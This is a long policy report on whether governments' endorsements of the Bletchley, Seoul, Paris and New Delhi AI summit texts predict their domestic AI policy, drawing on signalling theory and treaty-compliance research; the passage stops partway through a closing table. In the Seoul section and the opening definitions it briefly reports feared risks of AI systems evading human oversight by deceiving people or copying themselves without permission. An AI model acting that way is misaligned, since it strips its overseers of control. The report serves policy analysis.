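# Do Summit Declarations on Catastrophic AI Risk Predict What Governments Do at Home?

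## What governments endorsed and what would count as acting on it

Governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and another is due in Geneva in 2027. Each summit produced at least one joint statement, none of them legally binding. In the first and best known, the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most advanced AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A government that believes this ought to act on it at home, so endorsing the declaration might predict domestic policy. Testing whether the governments that endorsed it did more than others requires establishing exactly what they agreed to.

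Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large-scale harm from AI. That harm might come through misuse, as when someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon, or through loss of human control, when a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Endorsement means a government's agreement to a non-binding summit text, whether an official signed it or the organisers listed the country as a participant.

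### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the governments agreed on 1 November 2023, begins with the benefits of AI and with problems already familiar at the time, such as bias and threats to privacy. It then turns to frontier AI, where the governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They identified two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They attributed the danger partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

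This is a claim that catastrophe is possible, with no probability or date attached. Two ministers could both honestly agree to it even if one put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand and the other at one in five, and they would presumably want very different laws.

The promises are weaker than the claim. The governments resolved to cooperate on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research and to keep talking. The declaration addresses domestic policy in an "agenda" that includes "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". That item covers more transparency from private developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and "relevant public sector capability and scientific research". This list is the closest the declaration comes to a domestic commitment, so it is the standard against which observers can judge what governments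 do later.

Even so, the declaration leaves a great deal open. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. Governments pledged to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and noted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". Countries "should consider" the importance of proportionate, innovation-friendly regulation. A government that considered this and decided that no new law was proportionate would have kept its word. The heaviest responsibility falls on the companies that build frontier systems, but governments only "encourage" them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. The declaration has no budget, and its only deadline is the next meeting, in 2024.

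The text of the Bletchley Declaration does not show that any country signed it. It ends with a list headed "The countries represented were". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the attending countries "agreed to" the declaration, and later writers usually call it signed, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) do in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. The difference is small for most purposes, but it is a problem for this report. Attending the summit and endorsing the text were the same act, so the list includes no country that attended but declined to endorse the sentence about catastrophe.

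By region, the 28 countries were:

- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda
- the Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile, the United States
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea
- the Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates
- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom

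The European Union is listed as a participant in its own right. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, which shows that a country could endorse the text without having attended.

### Three texts from Seoul, and the matter of China

The second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three government texts with two different sets of endorsers, but people often call all three the "Seoul Declaration".

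Leaders agreed the first two on 21 May. The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They supported efforts already under way "to create or expand" AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, but did not each pledge to found one. They referred to a "broad range of risks" without mentioning catastrophe. The same eleven endorsed an annex on shared research, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The steps it covers "may include" exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together, with the aim of linking the national institutes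 in a network.

Ministers issued the third text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), on 22 May. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it alongside the other two. It uses "severe" where Bletchley used "catastrophic", but it is the most specific text any of these summits has produced. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or from one able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These descriptions cover both halves of catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control, and are specific enough that somebody could try to test for them.

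Ministers also recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. This is the closest any passage in the series comes to promising domestic regulation, but it falls short. Recognising a role is weaker than committing to act, a framework can be voluntary, and the sentence covers only models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models a company keeps for its own use.

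The ministers set a date for one of their plans. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit the following February. The UK government's press release announcing the result, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which is a stronger commitment than the ministers had made.

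Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed the ministerial statement. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not this statement, and Mexico and New Zealand were new. Accounts of the summit differ on China. The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, listed it among the countries attending the ministers' session, and the UK government confirmed that Chinese representatives took part in the discussion, but the UK's list of signatories does not include China. The Australian and Japanese governments' copies of the statement have the same names. The Chinese government endorsed none of the three government texts, but a Chinese company signed in Seoul a separate set of voluntary safety commitments by sixteen AI developers, which probably adds to the confusion.

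The governments that attended Bletchley were the same ones that endorsed its declaration. Six months later, at least one government attended without endorsing the statement. If the newspaper's figure of nineteen countries at the session is right, at least one also endorsed the statement without attending, because more than nineteen governments endorsed it.

### Paris and New Delhi

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called the third, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before the third meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) noted that the French hosts had added tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture. Velasco and colleagues worried that a wider agenda would pull the series into general arguments about technology and away from the most capable systems, for which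 no other forum existed.

In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French president's office released on 11 February, governments set out priorities that include access, labour markets, competition and the environment. They also say AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, "safe, secure and trustworthy", but none of the priorities concerns catastrophic or severe harm from frontier models.

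Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, were on the first list of signatories. Some reports give a higher figure because they also count bodies like the European Union and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, for example, gives 64. Six Bletchley countries were not on the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

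Britain and the United States, whose refusals to sign the Paris statement are the best known, gave different reasons. The British government cited "national interest", as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit*. British officials also complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, made nearly the opposite objection, warning the meeting against "excessive regulation". Because the statement made no claim about catastrophe, refusing to sign it did not retract the claim made at Bletchley, and it would be a mistake to code the refusals as a loss of belief in catastrophic risk.

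The European Union's process suggests how little endorsing a declaration involves. According to a notice from the Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure* (2025), member states voted in writing on whether to endorse the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument. The procedure opened on 5 February and ended the next evening, with every delegation in favour.

The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction. The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has seven themes, including access to computing resources, skills and energy efficiency. The passage under "Secure and Trusted AI" says that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important" and commends voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "safety" or "frontier".

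The New Delhi Declaration drew far more names than any earlier text. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Three days later, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS news agency, 2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91. The list now includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only Bletchley countries missing. Yet *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI on stage at the summit. The same article quoted Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, who said that dangers including loss of control "were discussed in the corridors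 with greater urgency than ever" but did not reach the official outcome.

| Text | Endorsers | Language on catastrophic or severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; New Zealand from October 2024 | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, EU | None; "broad range of risks" |
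| Seoul Statement of Intent (leaders), May 2024 | The same eleven | None; model risks as a topic for joint research |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU: the original Bletchley countries without Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand | "Severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons and from evading human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries on the first list, including China and India, and several international bodies; the US and UK refused | None among the priorities; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
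| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China | None; "potential security aspects" |

The language about danger weakened as more countries signed. Hosts may have softened it partly to gain signatories, but 27 countries from five continents accepted very pointed wording in Seoul, so numbers alone cannot have forced the change. Who hosted probably mattered at least as much. Velasco and colleagues observed that the early summits had benefited from hosts with expertise in advanced AI safety, and that later hosts might not have it.

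Only two of the six texts, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, contain a claim that AI could do very great harm. Twenty-six countries, counting New Zealand, endorsed both. Endorsing the Paris or New Delhi text is evidence that a government is willing to join in summit diplomacy, but of little else relevant to this report. Two further declarations followed in autumn 2026, and they bear more on treaties than on domestic law.

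### What would count as acting

Comparing governments requires outcomes that two people could check independently and agree on. The easiest to check is whether a country has an AI safety institute, under whatever name. Follow-through here means later domestic action that does what an endorsed text says governments will do. Founding an institute is a clear case, because the Bletchley Declaration's phrases about safety testing and public sector capability describe such a body fairly well.

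An institute can exist in name only, so its funding and powers need separate treatment. The useful facts are its budget, its staff, and whether developers must let it examine a model before release or can refuse.

A frontier-specific rule is a binding domestic duty that applies to developers of the most capable models because of the risks those models pose. This definition excludes voluntary codes because they are not binding. It also excludes bans on deepfakes and rules about hiring software, which govern particular uses of AI and would apply equally to crude and frontier systems. A privacy law may bind the leading AI companies, but it does not qualify because it binds them for reasons unrelated to their models' capabilities. A duty to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents to a regulator does qualify if it applies to frontier developers because of the risks their models pose,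 even if it requires little of them.

The last outcome is the repeal or delay of such a rule. Recording it identifies governments that adopted a rule and then cancelled it. A list of all laws ever passed would not distinguish them from governments that kept the rule, and a list of laws now in force would not distinguish them from those that never acted.

The United Kingdom shows why these outcomes should not be combined into a single score. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the British government responded to ChatGPT by founding an institute and hosting the first summit, but refrained from regulating the development of frontier AI. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so when they wrote in 2025. Britain acted early on the first outcome and had produced nothing on the third, so an average of the two would not describe its actual policy.

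The question can mean either whether governments kept their word, which institutes test, or whether they acted as though they believed the claim about catastrophe, which frontier-specific rules test. The Bletchley text does not require a frontier-specific rule, so a country without one has broken no promise. But someone who took the claim at face value would expect endorsers to do more than the text requires, and people usually have this larger expectation in mind when they ask whether the declaration meant anything. A government could easily keep its word without meeting that expectation.

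Six of the Bletchley countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) belong to the European Union, which is also on the list, so a single EU law could be counted as seven successes. Many endorsers also have no company near the frontier. If Rwanda has no law on frontier developers, that is weak evidence about how seriously its government takes the risk, since no developer there would be subject to it. The informative cases are the fairly few jurisdictions where frontier developers work or whose markets are large enough for their governments to set terms for those developers.

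### Prediction and causation

Endorsement might predict domestic policy without causing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14 of 28 endorsing countries later founded a safety institute, and that 16 of 160 other countries did. Endorsing countries would then be five times as likely as others to have founded one (50% versus 10%), and that correlation may be all that matters to someone trying to predict what governments will do next.

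That would not show that endorsing the text made any difference. To measure its effect, we would need to know what those 14 governments would have done had they never endorsed it, which nobody can observe directly. If 13 of them would have founded an institute anyway, the declaration produced one institute, and the gap between one in two and one in ten comes almost entirely from existing differences between the countries that endorsed it and those that didn't.

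There is good reason to suspect that endorsement and policy would go together even if the declaration had no effect on what governments did at home. In its press release on the day, the UK government (2023) described the countries at Bletchley as "leading AI nations". A country with a large AI industry and strong universities was more likely to be invited, and also more likely to want an institute and have people to staff it.

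The order of events also makes it hard to decide what counts as acting on a declaration. In a statement to the UK Parliament after the summit, the British government reported the launch of its AI Safety Institute when describing its preparations for the meeting. The institute is very unlikely to be a result of endorsing the declaration, which was agreed at about the same time. It could well be a result of hosting, since the host of a summit on AI safety has reason to want something of its own to announce.

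Velasco and colleagues make a broader causal claim. They count the creation of national safety institutes among the summits' early achievements, and they think the meetings led some countries to give AI governance higher political priority. They drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, who were well placed to see such effects and perhaps also inclined to see them. But the claim is about the summits as a whole. A summit can change policy through press coverage, contacts between officials or the scientific report it commissions, and all of these reach governments that endorsed nothing. If the influence spread widely enough, endorsers and non-endorsers would change their policies in similar ways, and endorsement would predict very little even though the summit had mattered a good deal.

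## When a declaration carries information: the theory of signals

Endorsing a declaration can predict a government's later policy only if committed governments are more likely to endorse it than uncommitted ones. A committed government here is one that takes catastrophic risk seriously enough to spend money or accept friction with industry to reduce it. Outsiders cannot observe commitment, so they must infer it from what a government says and does. Economists and political scientists study this kind of inference as signalling.

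### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or abandon without penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the game theory, think such statements can still be believable. Their example is a job applicant called Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. Suppose an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job, and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

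Most diplomacy falls between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a speaker who knows more than the listener and whose interests only partly match the listener's. It showed that such a speaker will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose governments' alarm about AI is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each government wants listeners to think it is ten points more alarmed than it is. Listeners couldn't rely on exact figures, because every government would add ten, listeners would learn to subtract ten, and governments would then add twenty. A choice between two words can still be informative. If governments below 30 say "concerned" and those above 30 say "alarmed", listeners will take the first word to mean about 15 and the second about 65. A government at 25 wants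 listeners to think it is at 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "concerned". With the same ten-point bias, governments would not choose truthfully among three words. If they wanted to seem 25 points more alarmed than they are, they would not choose truthfully between two.

The vagueness of the Bletchley Declaration's "serious, even catastrophic, harm" does not show that the governments were insincere, because a broad category may be all that speakers with mixed motives can credibly convey. But a broad category is informative only if some speakers choose a different one, and every government present at Bletchley agreed to the same sentence.

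Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for statements about what a speaker intends to do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the second restaurant" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together. "I will work hard, so you should too" fails both in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by slacking whatever the other does.

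Summit texts contain both kinds of statement. A government that says it wants to build model evaluations jointly with other countries' safety institutes is in roughly the same position as the friends choosing a restaurant, since it gains little from saying so if it doesn't intend to take part. But when a government says it will restrain its own AI developers, it may be in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would like rival governments to believe this and restrain theirs, whatever it plans to do itself. The statements about scientific cooperation therefore deserve more trust than those about regulation, even when the same ministers agreed to both at the same summit.

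### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an action that a government without the stated commitment would be less likely to take, because of what it costs. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send one. They can sink costs by paying for something at the outset, as when a state mobilises troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost.

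In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. Their examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in facilities for testing AI. Their examples of tied hands include public commitments to test models, unilateral policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies.

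Although that last list makes a summit endorsement look like a costly signal, CSET's own definition requires the sender to lose something by backing down, and someone has to be able to tell that the sender has backed down. The Bletchley Declaration's hedged promises and lack of deadlines make this very difficult. A minister who told parliament that a frontier AI bill would arrive by a certain month would tie the government's hands much more tightly, because the opposition could quote the promise if the month passed without a bill.

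A government probably still has some reason not to endorse a text that contradicts its policy. Its officials have to defend the text, and some of them dislike putting their country's name to things they think are false. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats pure cheap talk as one end of a continuum and statements that listeners can verify as the other. Summit declarations belong near the cheap-talk end, though not quite at it.

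CSET also discusses two kinds of cost that Fearon did not separate out. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, while reducible costs are paid up front but can be partly recovered later, depending on what the sender does. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested all four kinds in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Setting up a safety institute is a sunk cost, and its annual budget is an installment cost. A government that has lost interest can cut the budget without closing the institute, so the budget is separate evidence from the institute's opening.

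Even a very costly signal is informative only if its cost deters uncommitted governments more than committed ones. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, show how this condition can fail in a more extreme setting, where the United States tries to reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from calming its rivals, so it would accept the same up-front costs and bide its time. In a milder domestic version, a government that wants a national AI laboratory for industrial reasons may fund a safety institute generously without caring much about catastrophe, and its spending would then reveal little about its commitment.

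Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem. In most signalling models, a sender's intentions stay fixed, but governments lose elections and leaders change their minds. An endorsement from November 2023 is stronger evidence about the ministers who held office then than about their successors. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy helps a little, because repeating an assurance gives some evidence that aims have not changed. A government's record across several summits would therefore be more useful than any one endorsement if the texts made the same claim each time, but the claims changed between Bletchley and New Delhi.

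### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of the governments invited to a summit are committed. A committed government endorses the declaration with probability 0.98 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.90. Among 1,000 governments, 300 would be committed, and 294 of those would endorse. Of the 700 uncommitted governments, 630 would endorse. Of the 924 endorsers, 294, or about 32%, would be committed, so an observer who started at 30% would learn almost nothing from a government's endorsement.

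Now suppose a committed government sets up a funded regulator for frontier AI with probability 0.60, and an uncommitted one with probability 0.15. Then 180 committed and 105 uncommitted governments would have a regulator, so a government with a regulator would have a 180 in 285 chance of being committed, or about 63%.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a signal is from a committed government than from an uncommitted one. For endorsement it is 0.98 divided by 0.90, or about 1.09. For the regulator it is 0.60 divided by 0.15, or 4. An observer updates by multiplying the prior odds of commitment (here 3 to 7) by this ratio, so a ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds.

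| What the government does | Probability if committed | Probability if uncommitted | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is committed, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the declaration | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 32% |
| Declines to endorse | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Funds a regulator | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.00 | 63% |
| Does not fund a regulator | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 17% |

The strength of an endorsement as a signal depends mostly on how often uncommitted governments endorse. If only half of them did, an endorsement would raise the probability that a government is committed from 30% to about 46%, even with no change in how committed governments behave. But if almost every government that could endorse did, uncommitted governments must also have endorsed at a high rate, unless there were very few of them.

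When committed and uncommitted governments send the same signal, observers cannot use it to tell them apart. Game theorists call this pooling. One would expect it at Bletchley, because endorsing the declaration brought a seat at a prominent meeting and required no new law, while refusing would have meant explaining why. Selective invitations make the problem worse, because a place on the list is better evidence of a country's AI industry than of its government's fears.

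The table also shows why a refusal can be more informative than a signature. Declining moves the estimate by 22 percentage points and endorsing by only two, because in this example refusals are rare and most of the governments that refuse are uncommitted. The result depends on why governments refuse. A committed government might reject a text because it is too weak, as British officials complained of the Paris statement. If committed governments refused as often as uncommitted ones, observers could learn nothing about commitment from a refusal. An absence is also not always a refusal. Ireland is not listed among the endorsers of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but the European Union is, so Ireland's absence is not enough to conclude that its government had stopped worrying about the risks.

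### The case for soft law

The argument so far treats a declaration as evidence of what governments already believed. Defenders of declarations can reply that a declaration matters mainly for what it leads governments to do later, so it may be useful even if it is a poor signal.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, give this reply its theoretical basis. They define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations, with authority over them delegated to third parties such as courts. Softer law relaxes one or more of these features, and the Bletchley Declaration relaxes all three. Abbott and Snidal argue that states often prefer softer law for its advantages, so a government's choice of a non-binding text is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

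For AI, the most straightforward advantage of a soft text is that it makes the first step easier. In 2023 nobody knew which models a binding rule should cover or how to test them, so negotiating a treaty could have taken years. With a soft text, governments as different as those of China and the United States could agree at once that catastrophic harm was possible and leave the harder questions until they had better evidence.

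A declaration also gives people inside each country something to cite. A legislator who wants a bill on frontier AI, or an official asking the finance ministry to fund a testing team, no longer has to prove that the risk deserves attention, because the government has already said so in public. This could work even if the government endorsed the declaration only for publicity, because ministers may later have to explain to a committee why they are ignoring it.

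The third advantage is shared belief. Before Bletchley, a government might have worried privately about loss of control without knowing whether others did. Afterwards, each government knew that the others had acknowledged the danger, and that they knew it had done so too. This matters if governments would regulate provided that others did. Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar case, in which two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who goes after stag alone catches nothing. Each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever she plans herself, so she would promise to hunt stag even if she didn't intend to. The promise is therefore not self-signalling, and the game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that it should carry no weight. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

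These arguments still hold under pooling. When every government endorses a declaration, it no longer helps distinguish between them, but it strengthens the shared belief because more governments share it. Patell and Guest likewise classify private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk but still value diplomacy, because it provides the forums and relationships through which states can negotiate costlier commitments.

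How far the soft-law case applies depends on whether frontier regulation is more like the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma. If governments hold back mainly because they fear acting alone, a declaration could help them move together. If each would rather leave its own companies free even when every other country regulates, shared belief in the danger will not change what they do. The first-step argument implies that later texts should become more demanding. They did for the first six months, up to Seoul, where ministers described specific severe risks, but the Paris and New Delhi texts did not mention such risks. The strongest part of the case is probably that the declaration gave domestic advocates something to use, which does not depend on later texts becoming more demanding.

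### Screening and constraining

If endorsing governments do turn out to have stronger policies, there are two possible explanations. An agreement screens if it attracts states that would have acted anyway, and constrains if it changes what states do. Political scientists have argued over this distinction for decades in research on treaties, where the data are much better.

The dispute began with the encouraging finding that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, even when nobody enforces them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who has cut her district's music budget and then attends fifteen orchestra concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste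 of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, so she can learn little from counting mistakes unless she knows how difficult the music was.

Downs and colleagues call the treaty equivalent of difficulty "depth", meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty cutting tariffs by 5% holds if each side can punish cheating for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Without enforcement, then, states will tend to sign shallow agreements and comply with them. They cite the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where most of the emissions reductions came before ratification. They also observe that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, though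 they say they do not know whether states have to choose between breadth and depth.

By this standard Bletchley is very easy music. A perfect record of compliance with it would be compatible with no change in anyone's behaviour.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the idea on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signing. The Fund had encouraged this, urging members to remove their restrictions first and sign afterwards. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is therefore like testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. After adjusting for hidden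 differences, such as a government's attachment to liberal economic policy, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own.

Beth Simmons, whose earlier study von Stein had re-examined, replied with Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accept that treaties screen, since ratifying is burdensome and a government that does not mean to comply has little reason to do it. But they argue that a treaty can also constrain the governments it attracts. When circumstances change, a government that has staked its reputation will try harder than others to keep its word. Even the early removal of restrictions could be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to sign.

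They also challenged the statistics. Simmons had estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and by their account von Stein's method cut this to 13. They traced much of the gap to modelling choices other than the correction for selection, especially how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction. With those choices held constant, the correction lowered the estimated effect only from about 16 points to 13 for countries that had last restricted payments a year earlier. They also argued that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, the effect was close to Simmons's original figure. In one of these matched samples, the fall in restrictions before signing nearly vanished, with the rate dropping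 only from 70.5% to 65.9%.

Simmons and Hopkins are right that evidence of screening does not rule out constraint, and their statistical objections are serious enough that von Stein's conclusion looks too strong. But their explanation of how treaties constrain governments does not carry over to summit declarations. They argue that a treaty constrains because ratification requires a domestic coalition and because breaking international law damages a government's reputation more than abandoning a policy announcement. A summit declaration requires no ratification and is not legally binding. Signing one is too easy to screen out uncommitted governments, and those governments lose little if they then do nothing. If a declaration constrains anyone, it probably does so through the domestic advocates on whom the soft-law argument relies.

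### What each theory predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about the record, and several of them could be partly true at once.

| Account | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Endorsers differ widely in policy, and do no more than non-endorsers with similar AI industries | Endorsers consistently do more than comparable non-endorsers |
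| Informative cheap talk | Governments deliver on joint research and testing more often than on regulating their own developers | Delivery is equally good, or equally poor, on both |
| Costly signals | Budgets, laws and dated public pledges predict later policy better than endorsements do | Governments abandon funded bodies and dated pledges as readily as summit language |
| Screening | Endorsers were already moving towards stronger policy before they endorsed | Their policies looked like everyone else's until they endorsed |
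| Constraining | Endorsers keep policies that they would otherwise have dropped | Policy follows the preferences of whoever is in office |
| Soft law | Legislators and officials cite the declaration when they propose rules or budgets, and action follows after a delay | Nobody cites it in domestic debates, or they cite it without effect |

Timing will separate screening from constraining less cleanly for the Bletchley declaration than it did for the monetary treaty. Countries accepted Article VIII in different years, so von Stein could compare each country's behaviour before and after it signed. All 28 countries at Bletchley endorsed the declaration at the same meeting, within a year of ChatGPT's release, when governments everywhere were paying more attention to AI. A rise in activity after November 2023 could therefore have come from either the declaration or ChatGPT's release. Only New Zealand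 endorsed the declaration later, and one country is too few for a statistical comparison.

Governments whose preferences changed after they endorsed a declaration are more useful for testing the accounts in the table. A government that still wants a safety institute will keep it with or without a declaration, so its behaviour fits all of them. When a new administration takes office, or an existing one decides that regulation is bad for growth, the government's preferences conflict with the endorsement, and its next budget or bill shows which had more influence.

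## How often comparable pledges have been kept

Governments have made non-binding promises at summits for half a century, and researchers have scored how well they kept hundreds of them. The published average scores range from about a third to 100%, largely because researchers count in different ways. Anyone using these averages to predict what governments will do about AI needs to know what the researchers counted.

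### Summit promises by the G7 and G20

Two economists, von Furstenberg and Daniels (1992), were the first to score summit promises, in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* For each of 209 economic promises that G7 leaders made at their first fifteen summits, from 1975 to 1989, they divided the change the country achieved by the change it had promised. A country that promised to raise growth from 3% to 5% would score 0.5 for reaching 4% and −0.5 for falling to 2%. A country scored 1 for delivering the full change and −1 for moving at least that far in the wrong direction.

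The average score was 0.317, so governments delivered roughly a third of what they promised. Meaningless promises would rarely have averaged more than about 0.14, so these had some predictive value. Governments did much better on trade (0.76) and energy (0.67) than on inflation (0.22), the subject of 84 of the 209 promises. Von Furstenberg and Daniels would not say whether leaders had changed policy to keep their word or had forecast changes that were already coming. The main weakness of their method is that it scores governments on results, such as inflation, that they only partly control. Promises to adopt specific measures, over which governments have more control, scored no better (0.28), but there were only ten.

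The G7 Research Group, a network of students and scholars based at the University of Toronto, has scored selected promises every year since 1996. Its average across all summits and subjects is 78% (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). This is more than twice the earlier figure, but most of the difference comes from how the scores are calculated, not from G7 governments becoming more reliable.

The Toronto researchers also score from −1 to +1, but they convert each score to a percentage by adding 1 and multiplying by 50 (Wu and Kaur, 2025, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*). A score of 0 becomes 50%, and the old average of 0.317 becomes 66%. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, multiplied that same average by 100 and reported it as 32%. Converting both averages with the Toronto formula shrinks the gap from 46 percentage points to 12.

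The Toronto group's rules probably explain much of the remaining difference. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a government gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure. Analysts look mainly at what the government did, not at the result. Even an official repeating the promise counts in the government's favour, and a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still get credit. A finance minister who promised lower inflation, cut spending and then watched prices rise would score badly under von Furstenberg and Daniels's method but probably not under the Toronto group's. Analysts may also prefer promises on which governments can make progress within a year. But a government scores −1 if analysts search thoroughly and find no evidence either way. Kokotsis and Daniels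 warned against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

The newest G7 scores are in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which assessed 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The average score was 80%, down from 92% for the previous summit. Every member got full marks for continuing to work with developing countries on infrastructure. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. The vaguer promise was safer to make because it is much harder to tell whether a government has "worked with" someone than whether it has produced a roadmap.

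| Promises scored | Average, −1 to +1 | Multiplied by 100 | Toronto formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 economic promises, 1975–89 (von Furstenberg and Daniels) | 0.32 | 32% | 66% |
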